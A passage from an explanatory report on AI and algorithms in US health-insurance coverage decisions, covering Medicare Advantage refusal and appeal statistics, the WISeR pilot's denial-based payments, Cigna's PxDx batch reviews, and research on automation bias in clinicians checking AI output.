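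| Reversals as a share of appeals | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Reversals as a share of all refusals | 17% | 13% | 13% |

Plans reversed three to four times as many refusals per 1,000 requests for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals as for nursing facilities, because they had refused many more requests for those hospitals. They reversed a fairly similar share of refusals for each of the three types of facility.

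The high overturn rate for nursing facilities extended well beyond UnitedHealth, to which news reports largely attribute it. Healthcare Dive notes that UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and reversed 99.7% of them. For the overall rate to be 95%, the other organisations together must have reversed about 92% of theirs.

### What an overturn rate can prove

The nursing-facility figures show that plans reversed at least 17% of their refusals. The number of wrong refusals among the other 83% is unknown, because people appealed almost none of them. The plans were right most of the time if the 98 unappealed refusals were all correct, but wrong almost every time if those refusals were as weak as the appealed ones.

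It's hard to say which is closer to the truth. Hospitals and families may appeal only when they have a strong case, which would make the refusals they don't appeal sounder. But many people fail to appeal because they are ill, don't understand the refusal letter or can't wait. A patient who has just left hospital after a fall, and whose daughter has found her a bed elsewhere, may never learn that she would almost certainly have won an appeal.

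Even the 17% is not an exact count of mistakes, because some plans may have refused a request when a form or a doctor's note was missing, then approved it when the document arrived. KFF suggests that plans may also reverse so many refusals to protect their star ratings, the government's public scores of their quality. If a plan upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's rating. If few people appeal, approving their requests may cost a plan less than defending its refusals. In the nursing-facility column, a plan that reversed 21 refusals would still avoid paying for 99 stays, worth up to $1.6 million at traditional Medicare's average price.

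The lower overturn rates don't show that the refusals were right, because at this stage of appeal plans review their own decisions. Plans upheld 57% of the rehabilitation refusals that people appealed, and overturn rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86% between organisations. The organisation with the 14% rate might make better first decisions than the others, or it might be less willing to reverse them.

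The same reasoning applies to the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The claim has circulated since the lawsuit began, and Potter (2026) notes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that it spread again in September as if it were news. According to Zachary (2026), in *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, the families allege that the company reversed more than 90% of appealed claim denials and more than 80% of appealed prior authorization denials. If patients appealed 18% of claim denials, a 90% reversal rate would mean that the company reversed about 16% of all claim denials. If they appealed 1%, it would have reversed 0.9%.

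Neither figure would be the error rate of nH Predict, which could be measured only by comparing its forecasts with how long patients actually needed to stay. The figure of more than 80% isn't specific to UnitedHealth, since Mello and colleagues cite a rate of nearly 82% for Medicare Advantage plans as a whole.

A better way to find wrong denials is to have independent doctors review the files from a sample of all denials, appealed or not. The Inspector General did this in a 2022 study of denials from June 2019, just before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare. In that sample, 13% of the prior authorization requests that plans had refused met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered many kinds of care, so it doesn't measure how often plans were wrong about nursing facilities. The study does show that, before most of the current AI arrived, plans were already refusing care they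 should have covered.

### Was it the AI?

UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth, and was 12.6% in 2022. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite this increase in a July 2026 letter to the insurer. It was the main finding of the 2024 report, which drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The timing is consistent with the algorithm causing the increase, but UnitedHealthcare also got naviHealth's staff, training and way of reading Medicare's rules. The pandemic also disrupted hospitals and nursing homes during those years, so the starting rate may have been unusual.

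Two other pieces of evidence count against nH Predict as the main cause of refusals at admission. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool in any part of prior authorization in May 2023. If that is true, the refusals the Inspector General counted in June 2024 happened without it, and UnitedHealthcare was still refusing 12.9% of requests, about the same as in 2022. The company also says naviHealth doesn't use the tool for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, and the court accepted this because the families had no evidence against it. Yet Becker's, in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, reports that naviHealth refused 68% of requests for rehabilitation and 73% for long-term hospitals, more than plans' own reviewers or other contractors. naviHealth seems to refuse more than others do whether or not nH Predict is involved.

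This doesn't rule out problems with nH Predict, because the families mainly complain about its part in ending stays that have already begun, and the Inspector General studied only requests for admission. Other software could also have influenced decisions on those requests, as the "auto authorization model" apparently did. According to the senators' letter, UnitedHealthcare and other insurers were investing in predictive technology while their refusals increased, and their employees may have felt pressure to follow the technology's recommendations.

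Several possible explanations for insurers' refusals don't involve AI. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that for-profit plans refused 13% of nursing-facility requests and non-profit plans 8%, which suggests that financial motives play a part. The Inspector General found that plans and their contractors refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. This gap could come from a belief that residents already have enough care, which a human reviewer or a written rule could apply as easily as an algorithm.

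Missing paperwork must explain some refusals too. Insurers usually can't see a patient's full record, so they depend on what the doctor's office or hospital sends, which non-clinical staff often prepare. But if nearly every appeal succeeds once the paperwork is complete, a phone call to ask for the missing documents before refusing would have spared the patient a wait. KFF reports that a first refusal delayed care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

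To find out what the AI contributes, researchers would need a record of each request showing what the software recommended, who reviewed the request, what the reviewer decided and what new information came with any appeal. They would also need to compare similar requests reviewed with and without the software, which an insurer could make possible by introducing a tool in randomly chosen regions first. For nH Predict, the most useful figures would be about decisions to end coverage of a stay. The senators have asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices it sends to end coverage, how long patients have stayed by then, how many appeals succeed, and how soon a patient who wins gets another notice. The last figure matters because a new notice can come soon after a successful appeal.

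The government doesn't yet collect data this detailed. The Inspector General recommended that Medicare collect a record of every request, including the type of care and the contractor involved, but Medicare neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. It is testing more detailed reporting this year and expects to require it from 2027. KFF thinks the results are several years away. Even then, if the records listed the contractor but not the software, they wouldn't separate the software's effect from the contractor's.

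### The case for using AI in these reviews

Slow reviews also hurt patients, and most requests are approved anyway. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, they approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023. If software could approve the obvious cases at once, tens of millions of requests a year would be answered with hardly any wait, and reviewers would have more time for the difficult ones. The software's mistakes would also be less worrying, since it would sometimes approve unnecessary care but never refuse care that patients needed.

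Mello and colleagues, who are critical of how insurers use AI now, still see this as one of its most promising uses. They also think AI could help doctors' offices prevent some refusals by sending complete requests, and help them write appeals. If AI made appeals easy enough that most people used them, insurers would save less by refusing care. A plan that reversed 95% of appeals would lose nearly all of its savings from refusals if everyone appealed. Insurers would then have a reason to get the first decision right, or to defend more of their refusals.

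Faster reviews aren't always better for patients. UnitedHealthcare's "auto authorization model" saved time but also increased refusals. When a review costs almost nothing, an insurer can also afford to require one for more kinds of care. A hospital that once sent patients straight to a nursing facility might then need permission first, so the average wait could grow even though each review is faster.

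There is also a reasonable argument that reviews prevent waste. A rehabilitation stay costs traditional Medicare about $24,000 on average, and a long-term hospital stay about $43,000. Facilities earn money from each patient, so they have a reason to admit people who could recover at home, and many patients would rather be at home. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans would control costs, and that Medicare regards these reviews as a way to reduce inappropriate care. Some of the refusals that nobody appealed must have been correct, and a tool that helped reviewers spot unnecessary stays would save public money without harming anyone.

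Refusing a stay saves money whether or not the patient needed it, so spending figures alone can't show that a review removed waste. Someone would also have to compare refused patients with similar patients whose stays were approved, for example by how many later fell, went back into hospital or died. Researchers found no consistent savings from the earlier wave of utilization review in the 1990s, which is a reason for caution. The senators' letter also cites a 2026 review of published research that linked delays from prior authorization to measurable harm.

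No public data show whether AI has made insurers' decisions better or worse. Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers "complain that they are wrongfully vilified" but haven't shared the information that would support their side. They already have much of it, because every insurer knows which requests its software cleared, how long each took, and which of the patients it refused were back in hospital within a month.

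## What happened when Medicare paid technology companies a share of the savings from denials?

Unlike Medicare Advantage plans, the regional contractors that normally review claims for traditional Medicare gain nothing by refusing care, because Medicare pays them for what their reviews cost. Since January 2026, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), technology companies in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have used AI to review requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request.

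Each state in the pilot has one company. Genzeon works in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona, according to Hanson's *Newsweek* article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. The other two, Cohere Health and Humata Health, cover Texas and Oklahoma. The pilot is expected to run until the end of 2031, and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has said it may add companies, regions and services.

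The pilot covered 13 services in its first year, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records. They include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, some back and neck surgery and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. Emergency care is exempt. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites a KFF estimate that WISeR would affect 207,500 people in its first year. Some of them had chosen traditional Medicare to avoid this kind of review. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) describes one of them, a retired carpenter in Washington who then found that a private company's AI would screen his spinal injection.

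### Why Medicare started the pilot

Before WISeR, traditional Medicare required prior authorization only for a short list of services, such as certain outpatient procedures and repeated ambulance rides. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) justifies the change by noting that fee-for-service often leads to unnecessary treatment and that Medicare Advantage plans have used AI to reduce it. When CMS invited companies to apply, it also cited an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of American health spending.

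A needless back operation costs money and can injure the patient, so there is a good argument for checking some of this care. According to an article from the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, reviews could steer patients away from unnecessary treatment but might also delay care that patients need. CMS's argument based on Medicare Advantage is weaker, because lower spending there doesn't prove that plans refused the right care.

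Critics found the timing odd because CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating a pledge by private insurers to cut back on prior authorization (Yaver, 2026, *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*). A CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that both policies "serve the same goal of protecting patients and Medicare dollars". The policies can be consistent, since private insurers may review too much care and traditional Medicare too little.

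### From request to appeal

A doctor in a pilot state can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and wait to see whether Medicare pays.

A doctor who seeks approval before providing a service sends the request and medical records to the company, directly or through the regional contractor. The company dismisses the request if essential details are missing or if the service isn't part of WISeR. Otherwise, its software and staff compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules, which the pilot doesn't change. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval lasts 120 days.

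CMS calls a denial a "non-affirmation". After a denial, the doctor can add evidence and resubmit the request as often as she likes. She can also ask to discuss a resubmission with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition.

A formal appeal is much harder, because Medicare's appeal rights apply to claims for payment, and at this stage no claim exists. The doctor would have to treat the patient, bill Medicare, wait for the claim to be rejected, and then appeal. Few hospitals are likely to implant an expensive device if they have to appeal to be paid for it.

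If the doctor treats first, the regional contractor holds the claim while the company asks for the patient's records. The doctor or hospital has 45 days to send them, and the company has three days to decide after receiving all of them. If no records arrive, the contractor refuses to pay.

Since July 2026, companies have had to exempt doctors from this process if they have made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. A company may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. The exemption lasts at least a year, during which the company can check up to ten of the doctor's claims.

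### What a denial is worth

CMS calculates the company's payment for each denial like this:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The *regional benchmark* is roughly the average amount Medicare paid over the previous year when a patient in that area had the treatment. It includes most other items billed for the same day but leaves out the patient's share of the cost. The *discount* is the share of 2025 claims for that service in that state that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary. Medicare was already saving that money, so the company gets no share of it. The *quality multiplier* depends on a score for things like accuracy and speed.

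For a treatment with a $1,000 benchmark and a 10% discount, the company earns a quarter of $900, less any reduction for quality.

| Company's quality score | Multiplier | Payment for a denial | Payment for an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% or more | 100% | $225.00 | $0 |
| 60% to 84% | 95% | $213.75 | $0 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $202.50 | $0 |

When the doctor has already treated the patient, CMS uses the amount it would have paid on the refused claim instead of the benchmark. The guide sets the company's share at 25%, though some accounts give it as up to 20%, a figure Courthouse News quotes from EFF.

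CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards against wrongful denials:

- A licensed clinician must review every request before the company denies it.
- The company earns nothing if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins, or if an appeal succeeds. CMS takes back any money it has already paid for that denial.
- The company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times it refuses, and it bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission.
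- CMS audits decisions. It can demand a plan to correct problems, withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

Under the guide, a company can also deny a request for technical errors, such as paperwork mistakes. CMS's summary ties payment to requests that don't meet Medicare's coverage rules, but the guide's detailed payment conditions don't exclude denials for technical errors. A company might therefore earn $225 because a clinic didn't correct a form.

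### Which way the formula leans

Suppose each review costs the company $30, which is a made-up figure. The company loses $30 when it approves the $1,000 treatment and makes $195 when it wrongly denies the treatment and the doctor gives up. If the doctor resubmits and wins, the company loses $60 because it has paid for two reviews.

On these figures, a wrong denial is better for the company than a correct approval unless doctors overturn more than 88% of wrong denials. In Medicare Advantage, patients and providers appealed only 18% of refusals for nursing facilities. Resubmitting a WISeR request is easier than appealing, so doctors probably challenge a larger share of these denials, but they seem unlikely to overturn more than 88% of the wrong ones.

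The company also needs some denials to stay in business. If each review costs $30, it breaks even only when about 13% of requests end in a denial that stands, regardless of how much of the care is wasteful. For a cheaper treatment with a $400 benchmark, the company earns $90 per denial, so a third of requests would have to be denied. If doctors responded to WISeR by requesting only care that patients needed, the pilot would have succeeded, but a company that reviewed those requests honestly would go out of business.

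The quality multiplier does little to offset this. A company with the top score and 200 denials that stand earns $45,000. With the lowest score, it would need only 23 more such denials to earn more than that.

Losing the contract is a far bigger threat, because it could cost a company several years of income. A company that refused nearly everything would probably lose its contract. But CMS can punish only the wrong denials it finds, and it also saves money when treatment is denied. When a denial prevents a $1,000 treatment, Medicare pays the company $225 and keeps $775. Medicare may save less than that, because a patient who can't have an injection may have a different treatment that Medicare pays for. The company still gets its full fee when that happens.

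Exempting doctors with good records from review can save the companies money. If treatments cost $1,000 and reviews cost $30, a company that denies 10% of a doctor's requests earns at most $22.50 per request, which is less than the review costs, so it gains by exempting her. If treatments cost $2,000, it earns $45 per request and would make more money by keeping her approval rate just below 90% so that she doesn't qualify for the exemption.

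The formula gives companies an incentive to deny requests, which is strongest when the treatment is expensive or the doctor doesn't have time to resubmit. A WISeR company earns less from each denial than a Medicare Advantage plan, which keeps the whole saving. But the plan may have to pay later if the patient gets sicker, and the WISeR company never does. Doctors lose a fee when a company denies a request, so they have a reason to contest correct denials as well as wrong ones.

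### Did patients get less of the care under review?

The best evidence so far is a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in *JAMA* on 26 October 2026. It compared the use of these services in the pilot states and elsewhere during WISeR's first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), a physician's summary for employers, gives the study's main figures.

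| Change in use | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | Down 7% | Up 14% |
| Other services under review | Down 22% | Down 4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but never included | Down 2% | Up 5% |

According to Levin-Scherz, use fell relative to other states by about 15% for the injections and 20% for the other services under review. The last row shows services that CMS had considered suitable for WISeR but that nobody was reviewing. If an unrelated cause had been reducing use in the pilot states, these services should have been affected too. The researchers found no significant change in them, so WISeR probably caused most of the drop in the others. It may not have caused all of it, since use of the unreviewed services also ended up seven points lower in the pilot states than elsewhere.

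The data came from Epic Cosmos, a large collection of electronic health records, and included people who weren't on Medicare. WISeR applies only to traditional Medicare, so the fall among the patients it covers was probably steeper than the table shows, unless doctors also changed how they treated everyone else.

The effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned what evidence the companies wanted, or the companies may have fixed early mistakes. Some patients may also have waited until May for an operation they should have had in February, so part of the first-quarter drop may have been only delay. How much WISeR will save by 2031 depends heavily on which of these happened, and six months of data isn't enough to tell.

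Neprash and Barnett couldn't tell whether the avoided care would have been wasteful. Some of it surely would have been, because CMS chose services that doctors often overuse. But a count of injections doesn't show whether patients who went without one recovered or stayed in pain.

### The first months

Most of what the public knows about the launch comes from records obtained through EFF's March 2026 lawsuit against CMS. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first batch of about 1,000 pages, released in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that a second batch of more than 800 pages followed on 27 October.

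The October batch includes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months:

| Company | What CMS complained of | What the company replied |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | On 6 February, 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had fixed most causes of the backlog |
| Zyter (Arizona) | By 27 February, it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It had joined a month late; the faults were technical and didn't affect clinical review |
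| Virtix (Washington) | On 17 March, CMS cited blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply among the records |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal, due on 5 January, had also missed an extended deadline of 5 February | No written reply among the records |

Zyter added that by 28 February it was meeting the pilot's deadlines. CMS demanded that Innovaccer submit a plan to correct its problems and threatened to withhold payment.

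A rushed start is a more likely cause of these backlogs than the payment formula, because a company earns nothing by leaving a request unanswered. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and Innovaccer. About a month before launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. It would have earned nothing for those approvals, so at least one company was willing to lose money rather than deny care with a system it didn't trust.

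Patients still waited, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. In March, doctors and their staff in Ohio filled in a feedback form about Innovaccer. One wrote of patients "crying in pain because their procedures are being delayed", and another had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes on the bill. Angry people are more likely to fill in such a form, so the responses don't show how common these delays were.

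In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results. Hanson reports that procedures the hospitals used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. The survey was small, and hospitals have a financial interest because they lose income when Medicare refuses care, but the reported delays are consistent with what CMS told Virtix, the company reviewing their requests. In June, Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients were calling the pilot "horrendous".

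The formula could affect denials. Two companies alone denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. If all 20,000 denials had stood and the companies had earned $225 for each, the total would have been $4.5 million.

A denial rate above one half could result from paying a company only when it refuses requests, but it could also have an innocent explanation. CMS picked these services because it expected many unjustified requests, and clinics new to the approval process probably left out documents. The share of denials that doctors later overturned would help distinguish these explanations, though, as with insurers' appeals, it wouldn't show whether the uncontested denials were right. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that lawmakers asked CMS in June for figures on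 overturned decisions, dismissed requests and audits.

CMS's oversight worked in one respect, because the agency sent its first letter within six weeks of launch. But most of the problems it caught were easy to see, such as late letters and a portal that didn't open. A wrong denial that arrives on time with a complete explanation is much harder to notice. Hanson cautions that CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost needed care.

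### The fight in Congress

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before the pilot took effect. CMS says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay (quoted in The Dispute Index, *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*, 2026). Those clinicians work for the companies, so CMS's statement and the GAO's conclusion can both be true.

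Opposition to the pilot hasn't always followed party lines. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or similar programmes in traditional Medicare. In a 46 to 50 vote in July, though, Senate Republicans defeated the Democrat Ron Wyden's attempt to repeal the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

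The House bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot. They will have another chance after 3 January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A House Democratic task force has recommended ending the pilot.

### Did anyone test the AI first?

No public evidence shows how accurate the companies' AI is, or that anyone measured its accuracy on traditional Medicare requests before launch. In January 2026, EFF (2026) asked CMS for any tests of accuracy, bias and "hallucinations" (false statements that AI systems sometimes make up). The records EFF lists as released by early December include contracts, status reports, audit rules and applications from 66 companies, but no such tests. EFF says little is known about how the AI works or what data the companies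 trained it on. CMS is still releasing documents, so tests may yet appear.

The most direct evidence about testing comes from Innovaccer, which warned before launch that CMS's requirements kept changing and that it had no time for an end-to-end test with doctors. In April, three months after launch, it was still building or testing some features. These problems involved the whole system and may have had little to do with how well the AI reads a medical record. But without an end-to-end test with doctors, a company can't know how accurate its system will be in use.

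CMS chose companies that had already used such technology in reviews, and some may have measured their systems' accuracy for other customers. Those results would be of limited help here because traditional Medicare has its own coverage rules and its doctors weren't used to sending records in advance. A private insurer may also have paid the company in a way that didn't depend on denials.

CMS could have tested the systems cheaply by running them on old claims that its regional contractors had already reviewed and having independent doctors settle the disagreements. Its audits now check whether the companies' decisions follow Medicare's rules. These final decisions matter more to patients than the AI's recommendations, but auditing them alone can't show how often clinicians corrected the AI's mistakes and how often they accepted them.

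The lack of testing will matter more if the pilot grows. In a planning document from June 2025, CMS considers adding air ambulances, cancer treatment, MRI scans and drugs that have no public coverage criteria. Waiting for an air ambulance could be fatal, whereas a three-day wait for a steroid injection is unpleasant. If a drug has no public criteria, nobody outside CMS and the company can check whether a denial followed the rules. Even if the software made accurate decisions about back injections, that would be weak evidence that it could do the same for cancer treatment.

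Patients' main protection against a mistaken recommendation to deny care is therefore the clinician who must review it. In its October analysis, EFF questions whether these clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software.

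## Does a human sign-off keep the system in check?

Most of the organisations described so far promise that a person makes the final decision. WISeR companies can't deny a request until a licensed clinician has reviewed it, UnitedHealth says its doctors make every refusal, and hospitals tell clinicians to read AI-written notes before signing them. The promise is popular partly because the professional stays responsible for the decision and nobody has to prove that the software is accurate by itself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives unsettled liability for machine errors as one reason that hospitals use AI to advise professionals instead of letting it decide alone.

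But careful checking uses up the time that the AI was supposed to save. In the example of the $4 scan reader, a $15 check that caught every extra error cut the buyer's saving from $36 to $21. A buyer who bears a tenth of the harm gets that $15 back only if the check catches more than 75% of the extra errors, whereas society gains if it catches more than 7.5%. So this buyer has a reason to keep the signature, which rules or contracts may require, but shorten the reading that is supposed to come before it.

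### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-documented case involves software that may not count as AI. Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to review bills after treatment. The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise, one of its doctors has to sign the refusal.

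The investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records showing that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files.

The table compares that pace with slower ones, assuming that a doctor works about 333 hours in two months and costs $120 an hour.

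| Time per refusal | Total for 300,000 refusals | Full-time doctors needed | Cost of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | A third of one | $12,000 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 15 | $600,000 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 hours | 150 | $6 million |

One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. At ten minutes each, that would have been about ten years' work.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that insurers used to pay many small bills because reviewing them cost more than paying. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which required a nurse to screen the claim and a doctor to review it, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered a test for nerve damage, which it went on to add to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, so the ordinary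 process would have cost more than it saved. Ten minutes of a doctor's time would have cost only $20, though someone would also have had to obtain the patient's records.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is a simple way to speed up payments, isn't AI or an algorithm, and covers about 50 low-cost procedures. Patients have already had the treatment, and most pay nothing extra after a refusal, because doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for it. On its website, Cigna adds that it pays 94% of the claims automatically and that a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with an updated code. It also says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, not to Cigna.

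Much of this is compatible with the leaked figures. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims, Cigna paid about 4.7 million others without delay in the same two months. The real disagreement is over how doctors review claims. According to Becker's (*Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*), the company said that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually, in groups of no more than 50. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is right, the doctors can at most have glanced at the codes.

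A slower review doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, even though the test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx refusals.

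Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd ruled on the company's motion to dismiss in March 2025. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this condition because the company's doctors controlled the software. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He let the patients argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them, but dismissed their claims for denied benefits, with permission to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Patients usually can't tell what kind of review they got, and three of those who sued had no case over PxDx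 because, according to a Cigna medical officer, the system hadn't handled their claims.

The court has yet to decide what Cigna's doctors did. The March 2025 ruling tested only whether the patients' allegations, if true, would support a case. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from both sides' lawyers. The lawyers asked the court to give the patients until 29 October to file their argument for a class action. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

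### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Doctors who have time to look can still miss the software's errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgment should have corrected it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

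| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The danger is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the suggestions were simulated. The comparison is also with correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap is the lost benefit of correct advice.

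A newer study of mammograms did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers went through cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final test set. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras showed slightly fewer and shorter looks at the images. But when the AI raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases, up from 21% alone.

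False alarms are probably easier to catch because an alarm points to a spot that the radiologist can examine and dismiss, while a missed cancer gives her nothing in particular to look at. Experience also seems to help readers dismiss false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% normal without its help but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% normal in both conditions. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to the AI's false alarms.

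Rosbach and colleagues studied a task with less dramatic errors, asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cancerous cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but it also led them to abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one about 7% of the time. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first one. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

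Language models change the problem because they give reasons for their advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

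The doctors in that trial had 12.5 minutes per case, compared with ten in the Cigna calculation, and they had training that few reviewers get. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a better one would make such errors less often. But the researchers wrote the trial's errors themselves, so a better model wouldn't necessarily have made them easier to catch.

Having the AI explain its output hasn't reliably helped people catch its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI were right 61.7% of the time. With explanations added, the figure was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when an output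 is harder to verify.

Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, checked whether specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, so these specialists probably didn't just adopt what the AI wrote. Nobody planted serious mistakes in the assessments, so the trial doesn't show whether the specialists would have noticed one.

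### Is a doctor with AI better than either alone?

Human sign-off is meant to improve the decision. Whether it does depends on whether the person or the software is more accurate to begin with, and on whether the person overrules the software in the right cases.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only the usual reference sources had 74%. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians using the model therefore did much worse than the model alone, at least on written cases that already included all the relevant facts.

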